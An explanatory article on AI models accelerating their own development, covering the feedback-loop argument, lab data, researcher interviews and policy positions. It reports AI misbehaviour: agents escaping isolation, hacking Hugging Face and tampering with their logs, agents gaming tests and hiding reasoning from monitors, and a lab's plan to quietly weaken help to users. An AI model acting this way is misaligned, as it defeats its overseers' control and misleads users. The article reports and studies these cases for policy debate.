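# AI models that speed up their own development: the feedback-loop argument, the evidence and developers' responses

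## What it means for AI to speed up its own development

AI research acceleration is the factor by which help from AI models raises the overall pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before such help mattered. For decades the subject was mostly theoretical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Their co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Better models speed up the research that produces still better models. This can create a feedback loop, though researchers disagree about how strong it is.

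*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, in the 2000s and 2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the idea a central concern of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

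Good's argument began with a machine that was already better than everyone at everything. Today's systems are language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and code and then use as agents that write and run code, read the results and continue working, sometimes for hours. They work alongside human researchers inside companies, and they are better than skilled people at some research tasks and worse at others. A feedback loop could therefore start long before any model met Good's definition, and it might be impossible to say exactly when it began. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, argues that automated AI research will probably not arrive as one recognisable event, that in some sense it is already here, and that most of it will happen out of public view.

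### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). The work has roughly five stages, and developers often move back and forth between them.

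Developing an AI model starts with ideas, such as a different mix of training data, a change to the network's design or a new way of rewarding good answers. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, reports that AI systems now propose ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. At Anthropic, staff working with strong models now come up with far more ideas than the company can follow up.

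The next step is to turn the idea into code, where the change is clearest. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This work includes the specialised software that lets a model run on a particular make of chip. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said the model Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. A separate automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged.

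Researchers then run experiments, usually trying an idea on a small model first because it is cheap to train, and guess whether the gain will hold at full size. Anthropic tests each new model on a miniature version of this work by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative.

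The large training run is the expensive part of development, and it can take three months or more. An agent cannot make the chips run faster, but it can reduce the time they sit idle. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. Developers also keep improving a model after the main run. For instance, they let it attempt mathematics and coding problems and train it on whether the attempts succeeded, so the model produces part of its own training material.

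In the last stage, evaluation, the developer tests what the model can do and how it might cause harm. OpenAI has reported using code-running agents to help train, evaluate and secure future models. Models also grade other models. When Anthropic measures how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction, another copy of Claude judges the sessions.

Most of these examples are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, and the AMD story comes from a video meant to sell its shares. The examples show that AI now takes part in every stage of development, but not how much sooner the model is finished as a result.

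### Assistance, acceleration, automation and self-improvement

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using one phrase, usually "recursive self-improvement", for four different things.

- AI assistance: people use models for parts of the work. The typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August, going by a company chart that Willison reproduced. That is a measure of use. Whether the research went faster is a separate matter, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accordingly lists agent usage under inputs and the number of experiments under outputs.
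- Measurable acceleration: AI progress as a whole moves faster than it did before, and AI help is the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test that Anthropic has adopted in its safety policy. Progress must be going, or the company must expect it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than, say, a larger supply of chips.
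- Full automation of research: models do all the work, including the choice of what to work on. Automation short of that is a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the research AI performs; the share that models completed with only high-level human supervision went from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, in the figures that Chan and colleagues cite.
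- Recursive self-improvement: AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work, cycle after cycle.

Automating AI research is different from speeding it up. A company could automate all of its research and go no faster if a shortage of chips was holding it back, and it could double its pace with people still in charge of every project. AISI uses the term recursive self-improvement for the fully automated process. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, has a more demanding definition, in which a gain must strengthen the system's capacity to produce the next one. Repeating an optimisation many times is not enough. An automated laboratory whose models got steadily better at writing poetry, but no better at research, would not meet this definition.

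Many of the disputes begin with the gap between the first item on the list and the last. When Anthropic published its 80 percent figure, some readers took it as a sign that self-improvement was near. Others replied that an agent that answers an engineer's requests is far from one that runs the whole development process. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that experts at a July 2025 workshop had already disagreed about how far the automation could go.

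AI that speeds up its own development could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster through better algorithms alone, without more computing hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) set out the case for this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The emphasis is on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips require factories and data centres that take years to build.

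### The loop in two steps

Chan and colleagues reduce the mechanism to two steps. AI systems get better and faster at research, which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further.

The first step could be very large, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for models to do 20 million researcher-days of work per day, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. They divide the 10 trillion or so tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that models have produced on research tasks that would take a person eight hours. By comparison, the companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that models are as good as expert researchers and cost no more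 to run than present ones. It also counts all the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models, much of which now serves customers.

In the second step, the workforce can improve models by making each copy more capable or by reducing the computing power each copy needs, so that the same chips can run more copies.

Feedback loops like this are common in technology and mostly harmless. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, and this has not led to runaway progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ because it takes over a larger share of the work of making its successor.

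The feedback loop can fade even when better AI adds to the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI, because discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that doubling a model's quality also doubles the effective workforce. If the next doubling of quality needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, and each round is shorter than the one before if the pattern holds. If it needs three times as much research, the next round takes 50% longer, and the rounds keep getting longer. Chan and colleagues express this balance between workforce growth and rising difficulty as a single number, r. Growth speeds up while r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

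The loop can also weaken because experiments need chips, training data may run short, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A three-month training run takes three months regardless of how many agents are available. AISI notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In the published research that Wen surveys, systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but no study has yet shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

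### Effective compute and compute multipliers

Developers measure gains from better chips and better ideas on one scale, called effective compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A compute multiplier is a method that produces an equally capable model with less compute, and effective compute is the physical amount of compute multiplied by the gains from all such methods.

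Brown's example in the investor video is a model that needs 100 units of compute to train. With a 4x multiplier, the developer can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have required 400. Effective compute has quadrupled, although the physical chips are the same. Multipliers also stack, so if a separate discovery doubled efficiency again and the two gains did not overlap, 100 physical units would be equivalent to 800 units before either discovery.

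In this way, research can feed the loop without new data centres. Brown went further, predicting to prospective shareholders that Claude will eventually discover compute multipliers entirely by itself, so that their number grows faster and faster. The arithmetic is the same whether people or AI find the multipliers, but it doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find.

### Why ten times the work is not ten times the progress

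Labour uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies what a researcher gets done. It is usually much larger than the resulting acceleration in AI development, so confusing the two can lead to large errors.

A ten-week project might consist of six weeks of people thinking, coding and reading results, and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. A labour uplift of 10 cuts the six weeks to 0.6, but the waiting still takes four, so the project takes 4.6 weeks and goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the human part took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

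The cap can change. Better researchers, human or artificial, may choose their experiments more wisely or find ways to run them on less compute, which would shorten the four weeks as well. How far that time can shrink is one of the main unknowns in the debate.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that progress depends on computing power, data and research work, and that AI help directly speeds up only the research work. Linch remarks that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Because research work is only one of the inputs to progress, if AI help accounts for most of that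 increase, the labour uplift (the speedup in research work alone) must be well above 2.

People who accept every step of this mechanism can still disagree about two questions. The first is whether the loop will give already fast progress a modest, temporary boost or compound until a year's advances take weeks. The second is who should set limits, and on what. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would give users weaker help with building frontier models without telling them it was doing so, while the company continued to use its own models for that purpose. Willison notes that Anthropic backed away from the policy after an outcry among researchers.

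## The view that the loop is forming and needs limits now

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Brakel (2026) goes further in *We must pressure AI companies*, calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. He directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

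The case for limits has four premises:

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up can feed itself, because better models do better research on the models that follow.
3. Safety work and public institutions do not speed up at the same rate.
4. If policymakers wait for proof that progress is running away, they may have too little time left to act.

Supporters conclude that governments should start preparing now, and that some rules should come before the evidence is conclusive.

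Researchers mostly agree that AI speeds up AI research but disagree about how much. It is less certain whether the speed-up can lead to further speed-ups. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite estimates of r, the balance between workforce growth and rising difficulty, for three subfields of AI research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. All three central estimates are above 1, but in two of the subfields the plausible range extends well below it.

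### Anthropic's argument and its three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark write that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A month earlier, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had given a more than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

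People still choose which problems to work on, and one objection is that this choice matters most. Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems, a researcher who sets directions while Claude does the rest can run far more projects than before. Favaro and Clark also suspect that research judgement is another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

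This reply is incomplete, because if agents make incremental improvements ten times faster, they may also use up what the last big idea made possible ten times sooner. Progress would then depend on how quickly a person or a model finds the next big idea.

Favaro and Clark allow for something similar in one of their three futures, in which the trend stalls, perhaps because scaling doesn't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they would expect existing models to bring large changes. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the difficulty shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every ability Anthropic can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. This is weak evidence,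 because a curve that later flattens can look the same beforehand.

They think models will likely do most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. A government could use the same capacity to watch its whole population, or to manipulate people with messages written for each of them.

In the remaining future, models design and train their own successors while people mostly supervise. The pace of progress then depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly models find ways to use less of it. The authors are least certain about alignment. Models might solve problems that people have been unable to solve, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But today's rare failures might grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation until people lost control, and developers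 might be unable to tell which was happening. Ordinary life could change more slowly than AI research, because it takes decades to observe what a drug does over decades of use, however intelligent the models are.

Anthropic benefits if investors believe that self-improvement is near, and most of the essay's evidence comes from Anthropic. But Favaro and Clark also argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, which would hurt a company in Anthropic's position. They expect Anthropic would do so only if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

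### How a faster loop could cause harm

A developer that trains one new generation of models a year can test it for two months and still have ten months to act on the results. If a generation took five weeks, the next model would be in use before the tests on the last one had finished. Testing is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries advised on, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

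Society would also have less time. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. They are less worried about software, where AI could repair flaws about as fast as it finds them.

Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. Models already write training code, produce training material and grade other models. Suppose a model gives high marks to answers that look right but are wrong. A successor trained on those marks learns to write such answers, and may make the same mistake when it grades the next model. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which have aims their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors.

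Their main example of lost control, however, is an escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around the controls on them, but it doesn't show that flaws build up over generations, which remains a prediction.

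People may also become unable to check the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap. Agents produce code and experiments faster than staff can read them. Researchers who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot an error, and some results may rest on mathematics that nobody on the team has seen. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger jump.

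Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a developer can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who spend less time coding could spend more time checking the agents' work, although their employer might prefer them to make models more capable.

The difficulty of checking is also a reason to expect safety research to fall behind. An agent can quickly check whether a change made a program run faster, but it is much harder to check whether a model has become safer, because a model that hides its misbehaviour will also score well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities. They note that there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams less than other teams, so the third premise is plausible but not yet well measured.

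Faster progress would make a lead over competitors more valuable. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Chan and colleagues fear that such a lead could defeat the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, since these work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. A state that saw a rival about to gain this advantage might threaten it or attack first. Inside the leading company, a handful of people could make decisions that once needed the cooperation of hundreds of researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the danger is smaller if methods spread quickly between companies.

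Much of this could happen out of public view through internal deployment, which means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. Even an invited evaluator may be unable to publish what it sees. Salvaggio notes that METR said Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind its estimate of the company's acceleration because that evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques.

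### What researchers told Severin Field

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven of the participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify every other danger. One participant said it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or regulate it, and six mentioned the concentration of power as a concern.

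Sixteen of the participants also expressed doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Since 20 of the 25 were worried and 16 were doubtful, at least 11 saw automation as a serious risk while doubting that progress would explode. Field (2026) explains in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that his interviewees accepted the "self-improvement" but argued about the "recursive", that is, whether gains would compound into a runaway process and how soon. Those who doubted that this was near most often believed it might take a breakthrough, for instance in memory or creativity, that gradual improvement would not bring.

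Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or that the public would get a weaker version. Those in the first group said that releasing a model helps competitors and takes up chips the developer could use for its own research. Others argued that companies need revenue and cannot afford to hold back their best products.

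Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants attributed this to company researchers having repeatedly seen their own systems exceed expectations. A competing explanation was that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress.

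The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common the views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone identified the themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also predate the 2026 models that produced much of the current evidence.

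Participants agreed about the danger but disagreed about limits based on "red lines", capabilities that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the real danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Several participants who doubted red lines preferred mandatory reporting.

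### From "possible" to "policy must address it"

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for governments to act before the evidence is conclusive. First, progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. If r stayed at the central estimates and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation, and legal and institutional safeguards can take longer than that to establish. Second, the companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the matter, so a government that waits for it without requiring reports may never receive it.

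Their proposals are therefore partly conditional. Governments would build tools in advance, then use them in response to emerging evidence of benefits and risks. These tools include standard reports on how much research AI performs, independent tests before internal deployment, and procedures for pausing particular research work in data centres.

Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench rules that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes waiting as most dangerous under two conditions, both uncertain: extremely rapid progress and models that commonly hide their real aims. If both hold, there may not be enough time for the necessary safety work once the risk has become clear.

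Opponents say that this reasoning could justify almost any rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from advanced AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting sooner, because reporting produces the missing evidence. They concede that reports could lead to stricter rules later, but only if policymakers found the contents persuasive.

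The type of rule matters because rules differ in their cost and in how much harm they prevent. Let p be the probability of a harm, H its size, e the share of it that a rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule. On average, the rule is worth having if p × e × H is greater than C. If the harm is 1,000 units, a reporting rule that costs 0.1 units and prevents 2 percent of the harm is worth having once p exceeds 0.5 percent. A halt that costs 50 units and prevents half of the harm is worth having only once p exceeds 10 percent. With these invented numbers, someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could consistently support the reporting rule and oppose the halt.

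The calculation is little help when nobody can agree on p. For such cases, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI, arguing that the worst case justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. But limits also have bad worst cases, and the principle does not settle which catastrophes to guard against. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, while Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use its new powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

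Field argues that little would be lost by preparing for a danger that never arrives. That is fair for the measures he recommends, which are public hearings, government tracking of AI capabilities, and research on how to verify treaties. It would not be true of a cap on automated research, which could delay medical treatments as well as dangerous models.

The first three premises are empirical. Companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research and whether safety teams gain as much as other teams, and better data on experiments would narrow the estimates of r. The fourth premise is only partly empirical. Researchers can compare the time it takes to pass a law with the time fast progress might leave, but how much time is "too little" depends on how much risk a society will accept and who would bear it. Reporting and preparation are worthwhile even if the probability of serious harm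 is modest. Justifying binding limits on automated research requires either stronger evidence that the gains compound or a decision to give up some progress that might have been safe.

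## The view that automated research should be pursued under safeguards

People who support automated research under safeguards accept that the feedback loop is real and could be dangerous. They still want to build automated researchers, but with people in charge of them, and to slow down if the safeguards fall behind. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed the July 2026 statement on tools for slowing AI, according to Field's newsletter, The Attack Surface. Both companies are also automating AI research.

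OpenAI set out its version of this view on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration*, and in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both contain more doubt than one might expect from a company promoting its own plan.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman gave the 2028 date in a livestream, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that people can give a clearly specified research task, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. The automated researcher would still work under human supervision, both on alignment and on making models more capable.

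OpenAI reports that, by its own measurements, it has met the first target and is making strong progress towards the second. The intern still needs help: in the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too. But an automated researcher would have to need much less help, and meeting the first target is little indication of how long the second will take.

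In February 2026, Hyperdimensional said OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated interns by the autumn. But in mid-August, OpenAI's agents did about three workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation, which suggests thousands of full-time interns, or perhaps tens of thousands.

Other companies have similar aims. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, Perrigo (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

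### The reasons for going ahead

OpenAI's first reason is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. In Pachocki's version of this argument, such help is close to essential. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise, or act in situations unlike those in its training. He thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without more powerful AI. If he is right, a developer that refused to build stronger research models might never learn how to make them safe.

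Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming better than any person at breaking into computer systems, and some agents will pursue aims of their own or carry out malicious orders. He wants aligned models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He argues that there is only a short time in which the best available models can tighten the security of critical systems.

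This argument is more persuasive for software than for engineered viruses, given the contrast Chan and colleagues draw between the two. Faster progress also brings forward the dangers that the defence is meant to counter. Pachocki himself says the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Supporters also want the benefits sooner. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that technology executives say self-improving AI could bring advances in science and medicine. Anthropic makes the same case. As a hypothetical example, suppose that automated research brought forward by two years a model that could design a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If clinical trials took as long as before, the cure would still arrive two years sooner and could save up to 200,000 lives. Delaying the research would therefore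 also lead to deaths, although nobody could identify the victims in advance. The executives do not give real figures for the benefits they promise.

In the short term, automating AI research can compete with other science. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but that it does not prioritize this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. The promised benefits to science therefore depend partly on automated AI research that has yet to deliver them.

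The remaining arguments are about competition and about learning from experience.

#### Would abstaining hand over the lead?

If a careful developer stops automating its research and its rivals continue, they will soon have the best models, and the careful developer will have less influence over how the technology turns out. Pachocki reasons this way. OpenAI decided around 2017 that it needed far more computing power to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. He now thinks that directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement is the only way to remain at the frontier.

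*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which describes its Mythos model as edging closer to recursive self-improvement. An American company that abstained from automated research could therefore lose ground to developers that American regulators do not control.

The argument assumes that the developer is more careful than its rivals and that the rivals would advance almost as fast without it. Every developer would like to believe the first assumption. The second is less likely to hold for a company in the lead, since rivals learn from its methods and raise money to catch up with it. If the leader's departure slowed everyone down, abstaining would gain time as well as reduce the company's influence.

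If every company accepts the argument, each goes fast because it expects the others to, even though each may prefer that all of them go slowly. Pachocki says that his reasons for OpenAI's choice do not mean the field should collectively accelerate the research greatly, especially in the short term. On this reading, a company that fears losing its lead has reason both to keep going on its own and to want a rule that binds everyone. Pachocki calls for governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

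The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less willing to treat the race as a given. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he replies that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

#### Learning from small problems

OpenAI hopes to proceed step by step, fixing the safety problems it sees in today's coding agents before it relies on stronger ones. Pachocki wants developers to build up "safety cases" step by step too. These are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The alternative would be to hold back automation for years and then introduce it all at once, with models that nobody had watched doing research.

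OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face is an example of how this can work. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models train and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden the training environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

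But a break-in at another company by some 1,200 agents is not a small problem, and OpenAI found the weakness only after the agents had used it. Outsiders can learn from such failures only if the company reports them. Fortune (2026) describes a separate incident that OpenAI did not disclose, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

The aftermath also shows that restricting one model may do little to slow the research as a whole. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of their work to other models, whose use of computing power grew enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall, so total use hardly changed. The restriction may still have made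 the research safer, because less of it involved the model that caused concern.

### Whether safety research would speed up too

Despite the hope for automated safety researchers, Chan, Padarath and colleagues are concerned that automation may speed up safety work less than other AI research because safety work is harder to check. Safety could then fall further behind even if automation helped both kinds of research. AISI warns that faster AI development could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safety measures.

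Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 12 months and needs nine months of safety work on each. Agents then make capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. A new generation now arrives every three months, but the safety work takes four and a half. Even though safety research has sped up, the company now has to choose between waiting and releasing models that it has not finished checking.

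Pachocki attributes part of this imbalance to current training methods, which generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to measure. Judging whether a new alignment method will still work on a much smarter model is one of the skills that are hard to measure.

One reply is that much safety work is measurable. Researchers can have an agent try to break out of a test environment and see whether it succeeds. They can also plant known misbehaviour in a set of records and count how often a new monitor finds it. OpenAI's repairs in July were largely work of this kind, and agents should be able to speed it up.

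Alignment itself is more difficult. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is roughly whether a model tries to do what it was asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or it is in an unfamiliar situation. He is mainly concerned with the second, and he describes two ways of training for it:

- Developers can reward a model for following written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that plainly went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.
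- Developers can also use the data from which a model first learns, so that it starts from examples of good conduct. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this. The model learns to bend its good-sounding reasoning until it justifies whatever achieves the goal.

In both cases the method can look successful until the model is used in a new situation. An automated researcher could invent a hundred such methods in a week, but human researchers would still have to work out which ones would keep working.

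OpenAI's main tool for checking is also getting weaker. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The company monitors this text and tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which the company often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more of it without writing it down. If people cannot tell why an automated researcher recommends a safety method, they have less reason to trust the recommendation.

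Pachocki answers that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress on AI in general. Training models on human ratings of their answers was an alignment method that was also key to the first AI assistants. Monitoring a chain of thought became possible only when models began to reason in writing. Automated research might produce more advances like these, particularly if developers direct it towards them.

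These examples show that more capable models can make new safety methods possible. They do not show that safety keeps pace with capabilities, and people rather than models made both discoveries. There is little evidence from 2026 on automated safety research. OpenAI's measures of code, experiments and agent use do not separate safety work from the rest of its research, so readers cannot tell from them whether safety teams gained as much as others. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credits advances that OpenAI had long been working on and does not say that agents sped them up. A useful test would compare how long similar safety projects took before and after researchers began using agents, with outside researchers judging the results.

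OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace and does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its fallback is to slow down, which in the example above would mean waiting the extra six weeks for each generation while still moving faster than before. Pachocki believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum standards. The position therefore depends on companies choosing to wait, even though each has argued that it must not fall behind.

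### What governments could do without stopping the work

Pachocki wants governments to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars" that developers must meet before they continue. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce these bars.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* takes a more cautious view of government. Dean Ball wrote the essay, which the think tank Foundation for American Innovation also posted in February 2026. He thinks automated research will at least bring noticeably better models every month or two, and might bring superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of starting in earnest. Even so, he opposes binding technical standards for now. He doubts that officials could design good ones, thinks bad ones would probably make safety worse, and expects advanced AI to change which standards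 are possible and desirable.

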